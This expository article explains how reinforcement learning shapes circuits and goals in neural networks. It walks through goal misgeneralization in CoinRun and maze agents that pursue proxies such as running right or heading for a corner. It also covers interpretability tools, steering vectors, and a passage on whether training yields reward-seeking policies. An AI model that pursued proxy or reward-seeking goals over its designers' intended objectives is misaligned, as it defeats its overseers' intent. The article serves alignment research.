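# How Reinforcement Learning Produces Circuits and Goals in Neural Networks

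## Reinforcement learning, circuits and learned goals

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and the training process scores the outcome with a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to higher reward become more likely. In current work the agent is usually a neural network. Its designers choose the environment, the reward and the algorithm, but they don't write its decision rules by hand. They have to find out after training which computations the network has learned and what the agent will pursue in situations it didn't train on. These questions are related because an agent that steers towards an outcome must carry out some computation to do so, and researchers can look for that computation.

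### How reward changes a network

An agent's policy is the function that maps what it observes to probabilities of actions. One run from start to finish, such as a single maze, is an episode. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return as the sum of the rewards from a given moment onwards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

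With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at the end of a route is worth 0.86 at the start if the route takes 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. Discounting therefore favors short routes even if the reward doesn't depend on speed. The value function gives a policy's expected return from a given state.

Many of the agents whose insides researchers have studied learned by a policy-gradient method. After each batch of experience the algorithm changes the network's parameters θ roughly as follows:

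$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_t \big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy assigned to the action it took in state $s_t$, η is a small step size, and $b(s_t)$ is a baseline, usually an estimate of the expected return from that state. The gradient (the ∇ term) has one entry for each parameter, which measures how much a small increase in that parameter would raise the log probability of the action. The bracket in front of the gradient is a single number. If it is positive, every parameter shifts in the direction that makes the action more likely, and the parameters with the most influence on the action shift the most. If it is negative, they all shift the other way.

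The update strengthens whatever computation made a rewarded action more likely. If a network turned right because some of its units had detected cheese there, the update strengthens the path from those units to the action, but if the network turned right out of habit, it strengthens the habit. The update can also build up connections that previously had little effect, if a small change in them would have helped. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the environment's dynamics determine which episodes occur but drop out of the gradient, because only the policy's log probabilities are differentiated. This is why the method works with a black-box simulator. It also means that the update contains no information about why an action was rewarded.

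A single episode gives a noisy estimate of the gradient. An agent may make a bad move early on, recover and reach its target, and the formula will credit the bad move along with the rest. Such errors average out only over many episodes. Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by training a critic alongside the policy, which is called the actor. The critic estimates the value function and supplies the baseline. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) shows that subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state does not change the expected gradient, though a badly chosen baseline may fail to reduce the noise. With a good critic, the bracketed term estimates the advantage, which is how much better or worse the action was than the policy's average from that state. The simplest estimate that Murphy gives is $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, where V is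 the critic's output. An action therefore gets credit when it leaves the agent in a better position than the critic predicted, even if no reward has arrived yet.

The critic is a learned network, and its errors affect which actions get credit. The actor and critic often share most of their layers and differ only in their output heads, so a feature that researchers find in the shared layers may be there because it helps predict value, and may play little part in choosing actions.

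### Two circuits, one reward

Suppose a neural network controls a simulated mouse in randomly generated mazes and receives a reward when the mouse reaches a piece of cheese. In every training maze, the cheese is in the top-right corner. The network could learn to locate the cheese and head for it, or to head for the top-right corner regardless of what is there. Both strategies earn the same reward in every training maze, so reward alone cannot determine which computation the network learns.

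A toy calculation makes this exact. An agent at a junction can go left or right, and its network receives two signals. Let c be +1 if the way to the cheese starts on the right and −1 if it starts on the left, and let k be the same for the corner. The probability p of going right depends on the weighted sum $z = w_c c + w_k k$ through the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When the agent goes right with advantage A, the policy-gradient update adds $\eta A(1-p)c$ to the cheese weight and $\eta A(1-p)k$ to the corner weight. In training c and k are always equal, so each update changes both weights by the same amount. Training therefore raises their sum but leaves their difference at its random initial value. When the cheese lies the opposite way from the corner, $c = -k$ and the sum becomes $z = (w_k - w_c)k$. The agent's choice between cheese and corner then depends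 entirely on the difference between the weights, and so on the random initialization.

The tie breaks if one signal is stronger than the other. Suppose the corner signal has size 3, the cheese signal has size 1, and both weights start at zero. The corner weight then grows three times as fast, so the corner's contribution to the decision (weight times signal) is nine times as large, and the agent walks past the cheese. Real networks have to learn their signals as well as their weights, but some signals seem to get a similar head start. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) expect agents to learn a proxy, something that correlates with the intended objective in training, when the proxy uses simpler features or gives more frequent feedback than the objective. The agents they trained on mazes like these went to the corner and ignored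 the cheese.

Including training mazes with the cheese away from the corner would remove the ambiguity, because a rewarded step in those mazes raises the cheese weight and lowers the corner weight. The number of such mazes needed has to be found by experiment. A network can also contain both circuits and act on either depending on the situation. This possibility is central to shard theory, which treats an agent's values as a collection of such context-dependent computations.

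A network could also learn to pursue reward itself, because "do whatever produces reward" fits the training record as well as "reach the cheese" does. Alignment researchers disagree about how likely training is to produce this goal. Some argue that updates build mostly on computations the network already runs, and that a small maze network has no representation of its own training process to build on. Others reply that when the most rewarded behavior in training differs from the intended task, a policy that pursues reward will get more of it, so gradient descent will favor that policy. The likelihood depends largely on what the network represents before reinforcement learning begins. A language model may already represent rewards and training because its pretraining text discusses them at length, whereas a maze agent starts from random weights.

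### Features, channels and circuits

A network's activations are the numbers its neurons produce for a given input, and researchers describe them in terms of features. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define a feature as a basic unit of representation that does not break down into simpler independent factors. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define it as a structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence of a concept, and they also require that it affect the behavior connected with that concept. A feature need not correspond to a single neuron. One neuron may respond to pictures of both cats and cars, and according to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have neurons by spreading them over overlapping combinations of neurons.

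Agents that take in a game screen or a board usually have convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of activations that often keeps the layout of the board. This makes such agents easier to inspect than most networks. For example, if a channel has one area of high activation that follows the cheese in a maze whenever an experimenter moves it, the channel very probably encodes the cheese's location.

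A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. Language models learn a standard example by predicting text, without reward. Given the sequence A B C A B, one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text) copies information about each token to the next position. A later head uses that information to find what followed the earlier B, and the model predicts C. In a maze agent, a cheese circuit would consist of the channels that locate the cheese, the connections that turn its location into a direction, and the outputs for the possible moves.

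### Tools for testing what a part does

To fit a linear probe, researchers run the agent through many mazes, record the activations at some layer, and train a simple classifier to predict a property from them, such as which side the cheese is on. High accuracy on new mazes shows that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the property, but not that the policy uses it. Low accuracy does not prove that the information is absent, since the network may encode it in a way that a simple classifier misses. Barez and colleagues recommend control tasks as a baseline, to check that the probe is not succeeding for spurious reasons. If the cheese is always in the corner, a probe for the cheese and a probe for the corner receive identical labels, so researchers need mazes with the cheese elsewhere to distinguish them.

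In ablation, researchers set part of the network's activity to zero or to its average and observe how the agent's behavior changes. If the mouse still moves competently but no longer finds the cheese, the ablated part was necessary for finding it. In amnesic probing, researchers remove only the direction that a probe has found in the activations. Unchanged behavior after an ablation is weak evidence that the part is unused, because other pathways may carry the same information. Failure after an ablation can also mislead, since zeroing a channel may put the network into a state that never arises in normal play, and this disruption may itself cause the failure.

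Activation patching avoids some of these problems by using activations that the network actually produces. The experimenter runs the agent on one maze with the cheese to the left and another with the cheese to the right, copies one component's activations from the first run into the second, and measures how much the probability of turning left rises. A large rise shows that the component carries information the decision depends on, at least for inputs of that kind. Patching everything outside a proposed circuit instead tests whether the circuit is sufficient on its own, which it seldom is. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behavior, with backup routes and special cases accounting for the rest.

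A steering vector is a fixed pattern that researchers add to a network's activations while it runs. They often compute it by subtracting the average activations in one condition from those in another, such as mazes without cheese from the same mazes with cheese, and then add a multiple of the difference. If behavior changes as expected, the vector's direction has a causal influence on the agent. However, a vector that works in one set of mazes may fail in another, and it may shift several features at once, so successful steering doesn't show how the network normally computes its choice.

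### Learned goals and goal misgeneralization

A learned goal is an outcome that an agent competently brings about across varied situations, including ones that did not occur in training. This definition concerns behavior, so it applies whether the network represents the outcome explicitly, plans towards it, or runs a set of habits that lead to it. It excludes memorized routines, such as a sequence of steps that takes a mouse to the corner of one maze but fails when a new wall blocks the route.

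Langosco and colleagues turn this idea into a statistical comparison of how probable an agent's path through the environment would be under a policy optimizing some reward function and under an arbitrary policy with no objective. If the path is more probable under the first, the same calculation gives a probability for each candidate objective. The result depends on which reward functions the researcher lists and how plausible each one is beforehand. The same behavior often fits several reward functions. For example, a mouse that ends up in the top-right corner may be heading for the corner or for the point farthest from its start.

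Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one its designers meant the reward to teach. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts it with capability misgeneralization, in which the agent acts incompetently outside its training distribution. The distinction matters because better planning fixes incompetence but can make an agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and took time to collect.

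Definitions of goal misgeneralization differ slightly. The paper *CoinRun* (2023), named after the video game it uses, requires a second reward function that the agent maximizes in both the training and test environments, while its behavior matches the intended reward only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the concept beyond reinforcement learning and adds the condition that the model must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Under this stricter definition, a mouse that detects the cheese and walks past it would clearly qualify, but it is doubtful whether a mouse whose network never developed a way to detect cheese would. The two mice may behave identically, so telling them apart requires examining their networks.

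Langosco and colleagues give two preconditions for goal misgeneralization: the training environment must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training but diverge from it later. Nearly every realistic task meets both. The preconditions therefore identify where misgeneralization can happen, but they don't determine which proxy, if any, a given agent will adopt.

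### Five tests for the evidence

Some claims about circuits and goals have much stronger evidence than others. Barez and colleagues propose criteria for judging explanations of a network, including causal validity and stability across training seeds. Predicting goals from training also requires evidence about how the mechanism arose. The following tests cover both the quality of an explanation and the origin of the mechanism, roughly in order of difficulty.

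1. Researchers can describe the mechanism. They can name the parts involved, what each one computes and how the result reaches the action. A probe that reads the cheese's position at some layer falls short of this.
2. Intervening on the mechanism changes behavior as the description implies. If a channel encodes the target's location, writing a false location into it should send the agent there, and altering a random channel by the same amount should not.
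3. The mechanism recurs across seeds, that is, in networks that start from different random parameters. Recurring behavior is weaker evidence, as two networks can reach the same corner by different computations.
4. Researchers have followed its formation through training, using checkpoints (saved copies of the network). Finished networks can mislead about their own history, since the components that carry out an algorithm may change while the algorithm persists. A stronger version branches several training runs off one checkpoint, varies a single factor such as the order of the data, and compares the results.
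5. Researchers predict a new agent's mechanism or goal from its training before anyone looks. Explanations after the fact come too easily. In the toy junction, a suitable choice of signal sizes accounts for a mouse that seeks the cheese and equally well for one that seeks the corner, so the calculation predicts something only if the sizes are fixed in advance.

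## CoinRun: how varied training levels change features and goals

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a side-scrolling platform game, to measure how well agents handle levels they haven't trained on. A character starts at the far left and must get past buzzsaws, moving enemies and lava to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. The level ends if the character hits a hazard or after 1,000 steps. A program generates each level from a number, so researchers can train one agent on a hundred levels and another on a hundred thousand. Two early studies used CoinRun to examine how training data shape an agent. The first, from 2020, looked at the features a network uses to recognize objects, and the second, first released in 2021, looked at the goal the agent pursues.

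### Finding features and removing them

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained a convolutional network on CoinRun for about 2 billion time steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm. The network receives one 64 × 64 pixel image at a time and has no memory, so the game draws the character's velocity in a corner of the image. The network outputs action probabilities and a value estimate. Since the coin gives a fixed reward, the value estimate is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level.

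To find features, the researchers calculated how much each activation in a hidden layer contributed to the value estimate. They used a method called integrated gradients, which averages the gradient while scaling the layer's activations up from zero to their actual values:

$$\text{attribution} = A \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A)\, d\alpha$$

Here A is the layer's activations, F is the part of the network that turns them into a value estimate, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The entries add up to the actual estimate minus the estimate the network would give if all the layer's activations were zero. A positive entry therefore marks an activation that raised the estimate.

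The researchers computed these attributions for a few thousand game images and compressed them with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table by combining a few non-negative patterns. Each pattern was a weighted mix of channels, usually dominated by one. In the third of the network's five convolutional layers, the patterns matched recognizable objects such as coins, buzzsaws and left-moving enemies. The other layers were much harder to interpret. The patterns also helped explain errors. In one case, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature.

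Attribution alone doesn't show that behavior depends on a feature, so the researchers edited the network. For a pattern v, they changed the weights of the next layer so that it first multiplied its input by

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{T}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

This removes the part of the activations that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. Removing the buzzsaw pattern raised the share of levels the agent lost to buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its losses to other hazards barely changed. Removing the pattern for left-moving enemies raised losses to those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. Losses to right-moving enemies also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

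The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to them, so the edit had only about two-fifths of the effect of invisibility. Repeating the procedure raised this to at most about half before it damaged other abilities, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The edits are good causal evidence that the agent uses these features to avoid hazards, but they covered only hazards and did not test whether its actions depend on the coin feature.

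### The diversity hypothesis

The researchers noticed that the readable layer represented objects, and that object layout was exactly what CoinRun randomized. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, which concerns levels of abstraction such as simple visual patterns, objects or the rules of the game. According to the hypothesis, a network usually develops readable features at one of these levels if its training data vary enough there, and only if they do. They argued for "only if" on the grounds that a network trained on too little variety can do well by memorizing, without learning general features. They meant the "if" part more loosely, because a feature must also be useful for the task.

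Hilton and colleagues tested the idea by varying the number of training levels. They trained two networks at each setting, and two researchers independently judged how interpretable eight features of each network were. The table shows averages of the published figures.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four ratings |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
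| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

Every network completed more than 99% of its training levels, so training performance did not reveal these differences. The network trained on 100 levels had features that responded to irrelevant background objects. Its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, apparently because it had memorized how long each level lasted.

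Because the researchers set the number of levels themselves, the experiment is causal evidence that more levels made the features easier to interpret in this game. The evidence is not strong, because there were only two networks per setting and the ratings were subjective. For example, the two raters gave the same 100-level network 52.5% and 8.75%. They could also sometimes guess the number of levels from the value curves, and the researchers stopped rating once the trend seemed clear.

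The full hypothesis has weaker support. It links variety at each level of abstraction to features at that level, but the main experiment varied only the number of level layouts. The evidence for other levels of abstraction is mostly a correlation within one game. CoinRun's visual patterns and rules vary little, and the network's other layers are hard to interpret. The researchers also retrained the network with randomly generated character and object images, but their visualizations of its features did not noticeably improve. They suggested that simple visual shortcuts might still be enough to solve the game. They called the hypothesis "highly unproven". Generalization and interpretability rose together, but this does not establish that one causes the other.

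### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels. The levels varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so collecting the coin and running right earned the same reward. They then tested the agents on new levels with the coin in a random reachable place. Across ten seeds, the agents still avoided hazards, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They also tested the network that Hilton and colleagues had published, which ignored the coin too, although it had a readable coin feature. The experiment became a standard illustration of goal misgeneralization, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses it.

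Measuring how often an agent ignores the coin is hard because a character running right hits many coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, researchers at Aligned AI and their collaborators reported that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A simple script that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%. The small difference could come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. An agent they trained further to seek the coin, using Aligned AI's own method, reached it in only 71.70% of levels.

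*Goal Misgeneralization* reported an independent replication with a different learning algorithm, a network with memory and ten seeds. The agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it was hitting coins by chance. In a similar comparison, Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed visible coins somewhat less often than a policy blind to the coin would, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

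They then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. An earlier version of the paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), lists the share of such levels as 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10%. Agents trained with 2% ran past the coin about a third as often as agents trained with none, and larger shares reduced the failures further.

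This is a large change for a small difference in reward. In the Aligned AI test, an agent that ignored the coin missed it in about 41% of moved-coin levels. If the same rate applies when those levels make up 2% of training, an agent that ignores the coin loses reward in only about 0.8% of all training levels. This estimate is rough because the two studies scored their agents differently, but the difference in reward was clearly small.

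### Actor and critic

An actor-critic agent could ignore the coin because its critic undervalues it or because its actor fails to follow the critic. Langosco and colleagues found both problems. To test the critic, they compared its value estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, but the coin had no significant effect at any stage.

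This seems to conflict with the positive attribution that Hilton and colleagues found for coins, but they had already identified a likely explanation. Coins and long walls appear together at the end of every training level. If the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points there, the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same total on training levels, so the size of a coin's attribution there doesn't reliably predict what will happen when the coin appears alone. The coin feature may also depend on its surroundings. When Langosco and his coauthors repeated the feature analysis on levels with moved coins, they found no single pattern that detected coins in every context, though they considered the result inconclusive.

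The actor had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to value the wall at the end of the level. A test showed this by making the wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin normally is, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back. Instead, in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept running right and went through.

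The actor and critic can differ because the critic doesn't choose the agent's actions. In training, the wall was solid and the coin ended the level, so the actor never lost reward by continuing to push right. Inferring this agent's goal from the value estimate would therefore have given the wrong answer. The experiment is strong evidence about the actor's behavior, but it does not identify the circuit that makes the agent move right.

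### Color or shape

In CoinRun the agent chooses between an object and a direction, but the researchers also used mazes to test a choice between two visual properties, color and shape. In the 2021 version, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. Apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, it always went to the star, which matched the training gem's color but not its shape. In the final version, Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on a yellow line and tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way.

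These results suggest that such networks prefer color to shape, but a larger study found that this preference depends on which colors are compared. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. They found that shrinking the original game's images had made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time, which made the original comparison uneven. After they corrected this, most agents trained on a yellow line still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line.

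The explanation is that the network receives an image as separate red, green and blue grids, and yellow appears in both the red and green grids. An agent can learn to find a yellow line using either grid. If it relies on the green grid, it will also detect a green line, and choosing that line can look like a preference for shape. Changing only the random seed could change which object an agent preferred. To test the explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured whether each agent preferred a green or a red line. That preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the agents' choices between the yellow gem and the red line, so color channels explain much of the behavior but not all of it.

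They also trained 512 agents that differed only in their seed and found some with unique preferences. After training on a white line, only one capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An experiment with only a few seeds would probably miss such an agent. The preference for color also doesn't hold across setups. In the mazes used in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), shape usually influenced agents' choices more than color did.

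### Whether more variety gives the intended goal

More varied training levels tend to produce the intended goal, but only if they separate that goal from the proxy. The original CoinRun agents trained on 100,000 different layouts and still learned to run to the right, because the coin was at the end of every layout.

Training levels that separate the coin from the end of the level need not cover every possible situation. In the replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization*, placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to seek coins throughout the level. The researchers chose positions in steps of 10%, so although the range was narrow, the coin was away from the very end in about two-thirds of those levels. Narrow ranges do not always work. The maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained kept heading for the corner until the region where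 the cheese could appear was quite large.

The share of separating levels that an agent needs also depends on the task. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports the most direct recent test, which trained agents in three simple maze games and varied this share from 0.001% to 10%. When the proxy was a corner of the maze, ordinary training on random levels needed a share of around 10% to produce the intended goal. A game with keys and chests needed about the same share, but 1% was enough when the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese. The 2% result from CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. The type of proxy doesn't explain the differences either, since in both CoinRun and the corner maze the proxy is a position or direction and the intended goal is a visible object, yet CoinRun needed a far smaller share of separating levels.

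The researchers also proved that training for high average return can leave a proxy goal in place when levels that separate it from the intended goal are rare enough, because failing on them reduces average return only slightly. Methods that select levels where the agent has high regret can lower the share of separating levels needed to prevent this.

Variety can also broaden a goal. Brown and Young found that agents trained on a wider set of colors and shapes pursued more kinds of objects. If a designer wants an agent to seek one particular object, more variety of this kind could make the result worse.

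## Maze-solving agents: finding and editing a goal

The CoinRun studies did not identify the circuit that makes the agent run right. Researchers have made more progress with one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues trained. During training, the cheese was somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, this agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes walks past it towards the top-right corner. A team led by Alex Turner chose this agent's network as a test case for shard theory.

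According to shard theory, reward strengthens computations called shards, which later activate in situations like those where they led to reward. Several shards can be active at once and promote different actions, so a trained agent need not have a single objective.

### The forecasts

The team first reported its results in a forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). In the comments, a co-author listed the claims of shard theory: an agent's goals are active only in some contexts, and past rewards indicate which contexts; each goal consists of smaller circuits that researchers can manipulate separately; and researchers can use the rewards an agent receives in training to predict which goals it will form.

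Shortly before that post, Alex Turner (2023), writing as TurnTrout in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, asked readers to assign probabilities to possible findings. The team had finished its first round of experiments, but most readers didn't know the results. The table gives some of the readers' answers. A decision square is where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner separate.

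| Question | Some readers' forecasts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will the team conclude that one part of the policy pursues cheese and another the corner? | 65%, 70% | Yes |
| Does the agent plan towards a single objective? | 0.5%, 10% | The team concluded that it has several goals |
| Does the network store some influence on its decisions in an obviously readable form? | 50%, 65%, 90% | Yes, in channels that track the cheese |
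| Can an edit cut cheese-fetching by 90% and largely spare corner-seeking? | 70% | Probably, judging by choices at decision squares |
| Can editing 0.1% of activations send the mouse to a range of places in 75% of mazes? | 20%, 20%, 60% | Partial success, but no measurement on these terms |

The team did not answer every question. One author explained that the team included some questions to avoid revealing its findings. The first question is also a weak test, because it asks what the team would conclude, and the team favored shard theory from the start.

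The correct forecasts are only weak evidence for shard theory specifically, because readers could reach them without it. One reader, who had talked to the team beforehand, reasoned that the simplest algorithm would be to head right in general and go to the cheese when it is near. A more specific prediction is needed to distinguish the theory from its rivals. Before the project began, Turner had proposed that the straight-line distance to the cheese would be one such test, affecting the mouse's choice even after allowing for the number of steps needed to walk there.

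### What the mouse's choices depend on

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. The network receives a 64 × 64 pixel image of the whole maze and has no memory. Langosco and colleagues trained it with PPO for 200 million time steps on 100,000 mazes, with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. The mouse starts at the bottom left, and the mazes have no loops, so only one direct path leads from any square to any other.

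Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes. They discarded those without a decision square and those with the cheese in the 5 × 5 training region, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these. To find out what its choice depended on, they fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of reaching the cheese as

$$P(\text{cheese}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1 d_1 + \beta_2 d_2 + \beta_3 d_3)$$

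Here σ is the logistic function, the d terms are distances in the maze, and a negative β means a greater distance makes the mouse less likely to fetch the cheese. The researchers tried eleven measurements and kept the three whose coefficients never changed sign across thousands of random splits of the data.

| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Straight line from cheese to top-right square | −1.405 | 75.9% |
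| Steps from decision square to cheese | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight line from decision square to cheese | −0.516 | 81.7% |

With all three distances, the regression predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse gets the cheese. The mouse's choice therefore depends on the layout. The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. Turner and colleagues give one example in which the mouse detours four squares for cheese near the corner, and another in which it won't detour two squares for cheese near the start. This fits shard theory, since the mouse had only received reward near the corner. It would also fit any theory in which behavior is most reliable in situations similar to training.

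The evidence for the more distinctive prediction is weak. Discounted reward depends on the number of steps to the cheese, so an agent that had learned to maximize it would ignore the straight-line distance. The regression gave the straight-line distance a negative coefficient, as Turner had predicted. But the two distances from the decision square have a correlation of 0.886, which makes their effects hard to separate, and dropping the straight-line distance lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. When the team repeated the analysis on thirteen networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, the coefficient for straight-line distance was zero in three and positive in one. In a second set of mazes, the straight-line distance did not predict the choice in some regressions.

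One participant in the forum discussion used the mouse's behavior to argue against a common view of reinforcement learning, in which training selects whatever goal earns the most reward and the network's other tendencies only break ties. The participant argued that under this view, the network should always go to the cheese, because doing so earns full reward in training. Going to the top-right region doesn't, because the mouse still has to find the cheese once it is there. Another participant doubted that anyone holds this view, since it implies that networks would memorize their training data.

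The argument also overlooks a third policy, in which the mouse heads for the corner but turns towards the cheese once near it. This policy can earn full reward in training too. The network reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, so changing its policy could have earned it little more reward. Its behavior in new mazes is good evidence that it did not learn one simple goal, but doesn't show that reward failed to select among policies. Even two goals may be too few to explain that behavior, because in some mazes the mouse settles elsewhere on the right-hand side, away from both the cheese and the corner.

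### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The researchers looked for activations that tracked the cheese's position in a layer about halfway through the network. This layer has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. By moving the cheese around, they found eleven channels in which an area of positive activation moved with it, most clearly in channel 55. Setting all of channel 55 to zero made the mouse slightly but reliably less likely to go for the cheese, and they saw no other effect on its behavior.

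A channel that tracks the cheese might also carry other information, such as where the walls are. Mini and colleagues tested this with resampling, a form of activation patching in which they replaced the activations of the eleven channels with those from a different maze. If the channels affect behavior only through the location of the cheese, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behavior, while activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese were there.

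In 200 mazes, resampling the channels from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The cheese's location is therefore an important part of what the channels contribute, but not all of it.

The researchers got a less favorable result when they averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes and compared the eleven channels with eleven others chosen at random.

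| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---:|---:|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese moved. But when the cheese stayed in the same place, their effect was still about 70% as large, when it should have been close to zero. Turner thought these results were weaker than the hypothesis implied. The team suggested that the channels it had picked had an unusually strong influence on behavior, and that averaging over all squares hides large changes at the few squares where the mouse has a real choice. The second suggestion is plausible, because the test at decision squares showed a much clearer difference. Neither suggestion explains what additional information the channels carry.

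### Redirecting the mouse

If the network uses these channels to locate the cheese, writing a false location into them should send the mouse there. The team set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 unchanged. The mouse often walked to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation and ignored the real cheese. In other cases it ignored the edit, much as the unedited agent sometimes ignores cheese.

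To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues calculated how strongly the policy favors the direct path to each square. For a path of t steps, with action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, they took the geometric mean of the action probabilities:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

This puts short and long paths on the same scale. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647 over all target squares, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. These figures are not success rates. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete the path without a wrong move only about 1% of the time. The averages also combine squares that the edit easily steers the mouse to with squares that it hardly ever does.

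The edits worked best for targets near the route from the bottom left to the top right, and less well farther from it. Even for distant targets, they made the direct path more likely, but often not by enough for the mouse to reach the target. One author guessed in the forum discussion that editing about eleven activations would send the mouse to the top left of the largest mazes 50% of the time and to the bottom right 14% of the time, but had not measured either. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of locating cheese that the team did not find.

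The edit used a value of 5.5, about nine times the 0.6 or so that channel 55 normally reaches at the cheese. The edit shows that the later layers respond to the channel, but they may respond differently to normal values. The resampling test is better evidence on this point because it used only activations that the network had produced itself.

### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The team also built steering vectors that cover the whole layer. Let $A(m, c, x)$ be the layer's activations in maze m with the cheese at c and the mouse at x. The cheese vector is the difference that the cheese makes when the mouse is at its starting square:

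$$v = A(m, c, x_{\text{start}}) - A(m, \varnothing, x_{\text{start}})$$

The researchers then subtracted v from the activations at every step. At the starting square, this is the same as removing the cheese from the image, because the two terms with cheese cancel. The terms no longer cancel exactly once the mouse has moved, but it still walked competently and mostly ignored the cheese. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 81% to 3%, and the probability of turning towards the corner rose. Random vectors of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent.

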